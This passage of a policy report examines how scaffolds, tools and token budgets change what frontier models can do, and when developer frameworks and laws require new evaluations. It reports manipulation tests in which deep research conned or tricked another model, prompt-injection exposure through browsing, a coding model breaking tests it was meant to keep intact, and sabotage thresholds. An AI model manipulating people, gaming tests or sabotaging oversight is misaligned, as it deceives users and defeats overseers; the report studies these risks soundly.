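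Browsing also created a privacy risk, because an agent can combine scattered public facts into a detailed profile of someone. On 55 test cases that staff wrote by hand, the released model followed OpenAI's rules on personal data 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without the safeguards.

### Persuasion and the decision about the API

OpenAI tested how persuasively deep research could respond to opinions that Reddit users had posted with an invitation to change their minds. Human judges rated its replies more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time. This was below the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for considering a model far better than humans.

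Deep research was not as good at manipulating another model. When it played a con artist, GPT-4o gave it money in 36% of conversations. In a game where it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, it won 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini.

OpenAI also cited features of the product to explain the medium rating. Deep research was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low usage limits, so OpenAI reasoned that anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. This reasoning was sensible, but OpenAI could change the speed, price and limits without retraining the model.

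On 24 April, OpenAI raised the Pro allowance to 250 requests a month and introduced a cheaper, lightweight version of deep research, with five requests for free users. By then persuasion was no longer a tracked category, so the framework did not require OpenAI to revisit its persuasion rating.

At first, OpenAI did not offer deep research in its API, an interface through which other companies' software can use a model directly. The original wording of the card suggested that this was connected with OpenAI's work on persuasion, which would have made it a clear example of a developer limiting a product because of a risk in its framework. OpenAI withdrew that explanation on the day TechCrunch reported the decision. According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the company said it had worded the card incorrectly and that the two matters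 were separate. The corrected card gives no reason for keeping the model out of the API.

OpenAI made deep research available through its API in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reported that developers could use versions based on o3 and o4-mini, with web search, code execution and connections to outside data sources.

### Which model runs deep research now?

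The name "deep research" has covered several different models and sets of tools:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Release to Pro subscribers, using an early version of o3 |
| 25 February 2025 | System card; release to Plus subscribers |
| 24 April 2025 | Lightweight version based on o4-mini; access for free users |
| June 2025 | Release in the API |
| 17 July 2025 | A separate agent mode with a visual browser; the original product stays available |
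| 10 February 2026 | Switch to GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT; connections to apps and other data sources |

GPT-5.2 is the latest model that OpenAI is known to have announced for deep research. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Deep Research with New Controls* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's post about the switch, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* confirms that deep research previously used o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI may have changed the model since. Its list of deep research updates describes the new features but does not name the model, and in early December 2026 the last entry was still the one from February.

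That list doesn't mention a new system card for deep research either, and neither do the two press reports. If OpenAI has not published one elsewhere, the February 2025 card is still the only one devoted to the product, although it describes a model that ChatGPT no longer uses for deep research. Deep research can also now read a user's connected apps, so it handles private information that the original product received only if the user typed or uploaded it. The 2025 prompt-injection tests did not cover connected apps.

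Developers could use the older models through the API even after ChatGPT had switched to newer ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's API guide, *Deep research*, still listed the o3 and o4-mini versions.

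## How much can a product change what a model can do?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, using the same weights. Other researchers have swapped scaffolds and found almost no difference. The size of the effect depends largely on what the simpler scaffold lacked and whether the model can detect its own mistakes.

### Capability, exposure and safeguards

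A product can make a model more capable by giving it tools, memory or more time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example involving plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. With suitable tools, models could find the sequences for a plasmid in online databases, even when the instructions did not specify the sequences or where to find them. They still struggled to put a whole design together.

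A product also changes exposure, meaning who can use the model, at what cost and scale, and what outside material reaches it. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists customers of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services among those who would get access within days of the first organizations. This staged release didn't make Astra more capable as it widened, but it let many more people try to misuse it. Exposure can also put the product itself at risk. Deep research could encounter malicious instructions on web pages only because OpenAI had given it a browser.

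Finally, a product can add or remove safeguards. If OpenAI is right that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, then GPT-5.6 Sol was more dangerous on the company's test machines than in ChatGPT, even though the weights were the same.

Capability tests don't measure how many people can use a model or what safeguards are in place. OpenAI could give a model to a hundred times as many people, or stop monitoring how they use it, without changing any of the model's test scores.

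### Why Astra's score rose

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Scores reflect how efficiently a model plays compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the model's working memory.

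| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the Provider Adapter helped a great deal at every setting. Testing Astra at one effort setting also cost less with the adapter, roughly $17,000 to $23,500 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

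OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI measured this itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

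The better harness mostly keeps the model from losing what it has already worked out, and neither setting gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the lower scores understate what its customers could get from the same weights. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. An assessment of misuse needs the higher score, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse harness.

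Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the launch coverage, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### Coding agents and the shrinking gap

Researchers knew by 2023 that developers could improve a finished model cheaply. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and data generation. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same benefit. Most of the techniques had a gain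 of more than five, and some had a gain of more than twenty. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and some of the techniques involved further training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a scaffold on fixed weights.

Later results suggest that elaborate scaffolds have become less important for programming. AISI used the benchmark SWE-bench to compare the strongest models in a simple scaffold with outside developers' best agents. In late 2024, the developers' scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. By the end of 2025, the gap showed signs of closing, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

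Scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are consistent with this. On SWE-bench, GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of problems depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The narrower Opus range covers two versions of the model, so the harness may account for only part of it.

METR tested this more directly in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compares two commercial coding products with the simpler scaffolds METR normally uses. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Neither product made a statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's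 scaffold in 14.5%.

METR's result probably differs from the ARC-AGI-3 result because METR's scaffolds were already adequate for its tasks, whereas the Standard harness made the model discard its own reasoning. METR also ran everything without human input, although people usually check on these products while they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help even though there was no user to respond. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a person and a coding product could achieve together.

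*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a larger comparison, also found no benefit. It covers 58 chains of coding requests, four models and three harnesses. No harness raised any model's pass rate above what the model achieved with a minimal agent. With the full harnesses, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke tests it was supposed to keep intact in 36% to 62% of chains, compared with 26% with the minimal agent. However, the testers restarted each harness for every request, so they could not have detected a benefit from remembering earlier requests.

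A product can change the cost of completing a task even when it barely changes the model's success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A product that solves the same number of tasks far more cheaply could therefore still increase the risk from a misuser with a limited budget.

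### Do stronger models need less help?

Developers could worry less about testing each product if stronger models worked well in any scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running his experiment that they would, but found otherwise. He tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 of GAIA's research questions, and planned three attempts at each.

On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models he tested, but only about 6 points for GPT-5.5. On easier questions, the weakest Anthropic model had the largest gap of the three. The scaffold's effect therefore depended on the model and the task, and did not steadily shrink as models improved.

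The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. When those runs are counted as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. That difference matters less to someone evaluating a product than to someone studying scaffolds, because a product includes its tools.

Small samples are another problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold altered GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks by 26.7 percentage points. But there were only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

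Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used results from 22 benchmarks to measure how reliably the benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold, and how reliably they rank the underlying models. They defined reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for the combinations, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone.

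Adding tasks helps less than one might expect. Even with unlimited tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(fit) ÷ number of scaffolds]

where V(model) is the variation due to the models themselves and V(fit) is the variation due to some models suiting some scaffolds better. If the two are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of at most 0.5, and four scaffolds give at most 0.8. A developer that tests a model in a single scaffold can therefore learn a great deal about that combination and still be wrong about how the model compares with others elsewhere.

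A model can also behave differently in different scaffolds even when its scores are similar. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines Claude Opus 4.6 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from reading a figure. With another scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%, and the model failed in different ways.

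A product's scaffold can also change after the test. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, avoids commercial harnesses because nobody can reproduce a score once the company updates the harness.

### Longer runs on cyber tasks

The best evidence on a dangerous capability concerns how long the model works rather than which tools it has. A product's operator decides this, usually by limiting tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which criminals could easily afford.

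Success rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million. The token count doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by about 5 percentage points per doubling on average. The full 25-point gain could move a model past a capability threshold without any change to its weights.

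AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, this time the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. At the frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the suite has few long tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more.

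McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied several fields in the same way. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models they tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Results for six models on other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
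| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

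The gains in programming are small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This explanation doesn't apply to medicine, where even a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

Scaffolds also matter on cyber tasks, though the evidence is weaker. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares several scaffolds on 33 hacking challenges, using the same model. No single scaffold was best, and a combination of scaffolds running in parallel solved the most challenges. Part of that advantage may come from making more attempts.

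*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much an attacker with few resources could improve a freely available model. It tests repeated attempts, longer runs, revised prompts, a redesigned workflow and further training. With eight hours on one advanced chip, an attacker could raise the success rate on 36 challenges from a contest for high-school students by more than 40% relative to the starting rate. One of these methods, further training, changes the model's weights and not just the product built on it.

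### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

These results can't be converted directly into risk levels in a preparedness framework. Astra's gain of 36 points on puzzle games does not mean that the same harness would add 36 points to a test of hacking or biology. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The reasons for a gain apply to other tasks more reliably than its size does. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning should help most with long tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as many cyberattacks. It should help much less when a user asks a single question about a laboratory procedure. A larger budget should help where the model can check its work, for example by running a program or seeing whether an exploit succeeds.

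McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 when they did not. All the cyber tests in their study gave this kind of feedback, which is fairly realistic for hacking because an attacker usually notices when an attack has worked.

Real targets can also be harder to attack than test environments. AISI ran its two large simulated attacks on small networks without active defences, and the model already had initial access. Wei and colleagues note that failed attempts can have lasting effects on some targets, such as a locked account, whereas a test environment can be reset. The gains from large budgets are therefore good evidence about finding flaws in a copy of a program, but weaker evidence about breaking into a defended company. AISI says it does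 not know how the abilities it measures will carry over to defended systems.

In biology, longer runs probably help less, because the decisive feedback often comes from laboratory experiments that take days and have to be done by hand. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. The flat results on HealthBench fit this, although HealthBench tests medical advice, which is a poor proxy for laboratory work. Live browsing also added only 2 or 3 points to deep research's scores on two published biology tests.

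An effect from tools is harder to rule out. In AISI's plasmid example, a model can complete one step on a computer by looking something up, and an agent that could also check and order materials might remove several obstacles for a novice. But AISI did not test the same model with and without the tools, and the paper on the 153-novice trial warns against applying the results to models with extra scaffolding. Researchers have much less evidence about what a product adds in biology than in cybersecurity.

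A developer that saw no benefit from a new scaffold in ordinary programming could still find one in cybersecurity. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed, but AISI found large gains from larger token budgets on hacking tasks.

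## When do the rules require a new evaluation?

OpenAI has to run its capability tests on every new frontier model it plans to release. It has to run them for a new product on an existing model only if it decides that the product might reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards don't address. Google DeepMind looks mainly at whether a new version of a model has become more capable, while Anthropic reviews its released models together every few months. Legal duties mostly concern when a developer must publish or revise a report, and they depend on terms such as "material" and "substantial" that also leave much to the developer's judgment.

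### Early triggers counted training compute

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. It specifically included evaluations after a major algorithmic breakthrough or a more than twofold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). A developer that used 50% more computing power and made its algorithms 50% more efficient would exceed the twofold limit, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A shorter OpenAI statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, mentions the twofold increase only in connection with training runs.

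Other developers once had numerical triggers too:

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation |

If effective compute grew ninefold, as in Anthropic's example of a year's progress, OpenAI would have had to test at roughly two, four and eight times the starting level. Anthropic would have had to test once on this measure, at four times that level, and Google DeepMind once, at six times.

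These multiples are easy for the developer to check, but they don't cover a browser that someone adds to a finished model. OpenAI knew in 2023 that an advance outside the weights could matter. In one of its example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much better prompting technique and then forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The forecast is enough to stop the training until safeguards are in place. But OpenAI set no numerical threshold for advances of this kind.

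The 2025 framework has no compute trigger. In it, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, which makes a fixed multiple of compute a less reliable sign that a model needs a new evaluation.

### OpenAI's current test

OpenAI now applies its framework to deployments, which can be new or updated. A deployment falls under the framework if it meets both parts of a general condition:

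- It has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold.
- An existing Safeguards Report does not already address the risks of that threshold.

For a product built on a model below High, OpenAI therefore has to consider whether the product might reach High. If the model is already at High and has adequate safeguards, it has to consider whether those safeguards still suit the product and whether the product might reach Critical. For example, if OpenAI connected such a model to laboratory equipment, the existing safeguards might still prevent the model from helping novices, but the connection could bring the model closer to the Critical threshold for biology.

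OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its staff use
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the change means that the Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies
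- an incremental update or a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly and significantly more capable

Only the example of new frontier models has no further condition. For agents, OpenAI doesn't specify how to measure the frontier or what counts as a substantial extension of it. An agent that did the same work as existing ones far more cheaply might not count, even though lower costs can increase the risk.

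Most new products would come under the example about changes in deployment. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning access, the release of weights and "significant new features" as possible changes. Browsing could well be a significant feature, but it may not require a new evaluation if the existing reports still apply. If OpenAI had tested the model with a good browsing scaffold, it could reasonably argue that its Capabilities Report already covered a browsing product, which is one practical benefit of testing with the best scaffolds available. The argument weakens as scaffolds improve, and OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It might therefore have to retest a model even when neither the model nor the product has changed.

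The example about updates is partly circular, because OpenAI can't know that an update has made a model unexpectedly capable until it has tested the model. General benchmarks, which developers run anyway, would show a broad improvement but could miss one confined to virology. The word "unexpectedly" is also odd, since predicting a large gain doesn't make it safer. The general condition would still cover a predicted gain that gave the model a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

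The framework applies to deployments, but OpenAI promises to run its Scalable Evaluations on "every covered model". It could therefore respond to a new product by testing the underlying model in a strong general-purpose scaffold, without testing the product itself. That may be the stricter test for dangerous capabilities, but it would not show whether the product's own safeguards work. If the model is at High or above, OpenAI has to establish that separately in the Safeguards Report.

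OpenAI must also act if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected. It must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A new jailbreak could therefore require a review of the safeguards without new capability tests.

### Fine-tuned models and unclear cases

Under a footnote to the framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one that did not reach High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. A model can be derived by fine-tuning (training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples), distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run).

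This presumption is sensible for quantization, which saves computing power and normally adds no ability. It is less safe for fine-tuning, because a developer may fine-tune a model to give it a new skill. For example, OpenAI made deep research by further training an early version of o3 on browsing tasks. Under the footnote in the current rules, such a project would initially be presumed not to need extra measures, but it could still need an evaluation if the resulting agent extended the frontier.

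The footnote also matters less as models improve, because it doesn't apply to models derived from one at High or Critical. OpenAI therefore can't use it for a small model distilled from Astra. Such a model might be much weaker than Astra, but OpenAI would need another reason to treat it as less dangerous.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. OpenAI must record the group's decisions and reasons internally, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only "major deployments". If the group decided that a product needed no evaluation, the public might never learn that it had considered the matter.

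OpenAI now requires safety reviews before internal use and before external release, even if no gain in capability has been found. This makes it harder to overlook a model whose surroundings change while its weights stay the same. The published description doesn't cover what happens when a model already in external use moves from ChatGPT to the API or gains a new tool.

The rewritten framework may settle this. In August, OpenAI promised a version that would better reflect future models' capabilities and "the environments in which they operate".

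### Google DeepMind looks for a more capable version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. This is a full check of the model against the company's capability levels. For later versions of the same model, Google DeepMind repeats the assessment only if two conditions hold:

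- The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- The company believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

Google DeepMind screens various versions of a model after a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training, to find out whether they need a new evaluation. It looks at each version's origin, size, scores on general benchmarks, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The company may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It may screen models behind the frontier in the same way to see whether they need a full assessment.

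This procedure avoids much of the circularity in OpenAI's example about updates, because Google DeepMind commits to running a quick test that can trigger a full assessment. It also compares each new version with the last fully assessed version, not just the previous one. Suppose a developer releases five updates and each raises the score on a hacking test by 4 percentage points. Each gain looks small, but the total since the last full assessment is 20 points. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a baseline for judging an incremental update.

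Google DeepMind's triggers are less suited to products. It screens models after post-training, so adding a browser without changing the weights would not clearly trigger a new screening. The company tries to account for this in the original assessment by testing the model with scaffolding and computing power similar to what people are likely to use in building systems with it. It also continues to manage risks after deployment and tries to learn from incidents and monitoring. These measures could lead it to reassess a model because of a product, but they don't require it to do so for every product.

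Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its governance body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the capability levels.

### Anthropic reviews its models together

Each of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports covers all its released models, so a product built on a model already in use would normally come up in the next report. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic also says that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

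This could leave a product without a full review for several months. However, the safety arguments Anthropic recommends cover what people can do through "product surfaces", the interfaces through which they use a model, as well as what they could do with stolen weights. If a developer added a tool that made a pathogen much easier to produce, its old safety argument might fail even though the model had not changed.

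One of Anthropic's thresholds depends directly on how a model is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic considers stronger protections necessary if such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model control over the training of the next one. OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cybersecurity don't depend on how much people rely on a model.

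### When a European report goes out of date

The EU's Code of Practice is the main source of legal pressure to reassess a model after release. Developers that follow it document their risk assessments in a Model Report. OpenAI explains in its 2026 governance document how it plans to keep its reports current.

OpenAI will complete a new assessment of systemic risk and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It gives three examples:

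- Further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities.
- The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases the risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

The governance document's example about integration comes closer to a product trigger than anything in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI might have to reassess an unchanged model after connecting it to users' email or to a tool for ordering chemicals. A material increase in risk could be enough to require this, whereas under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI would first have to find a plausible chance of reaching a threshold with inadequate safeguards. But OpenAI judges which increases are material, and it has given no figure or test for deciding.

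OpenAI can also set triggers for a new assessment in advance. When it accepts a model's risks, it documents its reasons, along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. For example, it could specify that its reasons assume the model has no access to laboratory equipment. A later product that gave the model such access would then clearly call for a new assessment.

Every six months, OpenAI must decide whether to update the reports for its most capable models. This is a deadline for a decision and doesn't guarantee any new tests. OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary in any of these circumstances:

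- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exception for planned releases avoids work on a model that customers may soon stop using, but plans can fail. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, then shelved the release. If a six-month check on an older model had been due shortly before that decision, the company could have skipped the update because of a successor that was never released. Even when a successor is released, the older model usually remains available, at least for a time.

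The exception for similarly safe or safer models lets a developer rely on an assessment it has already made. This is reasonable when two models are nearly alike, such as when one is a smaller copy of the other. The earlier assessment could be misleading if the developer compared only the models and ignored a difference in their tools. A weaker model that can order materials and operate equipment may be more dangerous than a stronger one that can only answer questions.

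Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests to see whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. It may do this, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed, but it does not promise to run the tests every time. Its commitment to revise reports covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act, so it might not apply to a model offered only in the United States.

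### California and New York

California's act requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. OpenAI uses its Model Report to meet the reporting requirement.

The act requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a substantial modification has occurred, but it does not set a numerical limit. Google DeepMind's two conditions for repeating an assessment also serve as its test for a "substantial modification". OpenAI doesn't use that phrase in its governance document. Its closest equivalent is the list of material changes that could make a European report out of date.

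The Californian rule is most naturally read as covering changes to the model, such as further training. Putting an unchanged model into a new research product would probably not count as modifying it, though someone could argue that a model with new tools is in effect a different version. Even when the rule applies, it mainly requires disclosure. The developer's own framework largely determines which tests it has to run first, so if that framework requires new tests in only a few situations, the law can enforce less.

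The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's act, so its requirements for products are unlikely to be very different.

### Five changes compared

The table applies these rules to five common changes. In each case, the original model is a frontier model that its developer has already evaluated and released. "Judgement" marks where the rules' wording does not settle the answer.

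| Change | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Google DeepMind's framework | Reports under EU and Californian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding browsing to unchanged weights | Judgement: required if browsing is a significant feature and the old reports no longer apply | Probably not required, since there is no new version of the model | EU: judgement about whether risk rises materially. California: probably no new report |
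| Training the model further for browsing | Judgement: required if the agent substantially extends the frontier, or if the gain is unexpectedly large | Screening after training; judgement about a full assessment | EU: judgement about whether capabilities change materially. California: judgement about whether the modification is substantial |
| Opening an API | Judgement: required if the old reports no longer apply | Probably not required | EU: judgement about whether the new use materially increases risk. California: probably no new report |
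| Replacing the model under an existing product | Required for a new frontier model; judgement about whether the product needs anything more | Required before a new frontier model's first external deployment; no separate rule for the product | A new covered model needs a report; judgement about the effect of the product's tools |
| An outside company building a research agent through the API | No duty for the outside company; judgement about whether OpenAI must reassess its model | No duty for the outside company; judgement about whether Google DeepMind must reassess its model | Normally no model report from the outside company |

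Anthropic would normally consider all these changes to its own models in its next Risk Report, but it would have to decide whether any was serious enough to act on sooner.

When a developer adds browsing to a model without changing its weights, the need for a new evaluation depends largely on how the model was originally tested. Tests that used only a text prompt provide little evidence about an agent that can search for half an hour. If the testers gave the model a browser, good tools and a long run, they may have already measured everything the new product adds. Two developers could therefore add identical features to similar models, and only one would need to test again.

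Further training makes a new evaluation more likely under every set of rules, because it can change what the model knows and how well it uses tools. But none of the rules automatically requires a full evaluation. A little training to improve citation formatting would hardly justify one, while a long course of reinforcement learning that taught the model to plan and carry out research probably would. The developer has to decide where between these examples the duty begins.

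An API mainly changes who can use a model and what they can build with it. Customers may supply their own tools, run many copies at once or remove features that limited the original product. The Capabilities Report may still be sound if the testers used strong scaffolds. The Safeguards Report is more likely to need changes, because protections that OpenAI built into ChatGPT may not work in a customer's software. The case for a new evaluation is stronger if the API also lets customers fine-tune the model, since OpenAI lists fine-tuning access among its examples.

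When a developer replaces the model under an existing product, it must have evaluated the new model if that model is at the frontier, though it may have done so months earlier for a different release. The developer must then decide whether the earlier tests covered the tools and data that the product gives the new model. None of these rules depend on the product's name, so an evaluation of the old version doesn't carry over just because the product looks the same to users.

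### What an outside company has to do

OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI. A start-up that connects an OpenAI model to a search engine, a database and a report-writing program has no duty under the framework to test the resulting product for dangerous capabilities. The start-up may have made the model considerably more useful for misuse without noticing, because it probably tests the quality of the reports.

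European law could treat a company as the provider of a model in its own right if it modified the model enough. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave an indicative test based on training compute:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would have to use more than a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵. A company that doesn't know the original figure can set the cutoff at a third of 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. That cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than an ordinary fine-tuning project needs.

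Adding tools, prompts and memory to a model uses no training compute, so a company could build the world's best hacking agent from someone else's model and still score zero on this measure. The test usefully spares thousands of small businesses from duties meant for the makers of the largest models. But it counts only how much a company has trained a model, so it misses any gains from scaffolds and longer runs.

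California's act likewise applies to developers that train a model with enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model, so it would not cover a typical API customer. Other laws may apply to the finished agent. In the EU, for instance, a company whose system helped employers choose job applicants could have duties because of that use, but they would not normally include checking whether the system could help someone make a biological weapon.

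The original developer therefore has to anticipate what its customers will build. OpenAI can do this partly by testing with strong scaffolds and by monitoring the API and banning customers who misuse it. If an outside agent showed that the model could do much more than OpenAI had measured, OpenAI's promise to reassess its evaluations would become relevant. The agent's maker would normally have no duty under these rules to look for that evidence or pass it on.

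## Which products have had their own evaluation?

OpenAI has run broad capability tests on some of its products and based its ratings of others mostly on the underlying model. It tested ChatGPT agent in all three tracked categories, adapted two tests for Operator, and relied mainly on its earlier work on o3 to rate the first version of Codex. As its programming models came closer to a threshold, OpenAI published more separate results for them.

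### Operator and its two adapted tests

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a preview for a limited group of users. The agent looks at screenshots of a web browser and controls it with a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI made the underlying model by training GPT-4o further, so Operator had its own weights.

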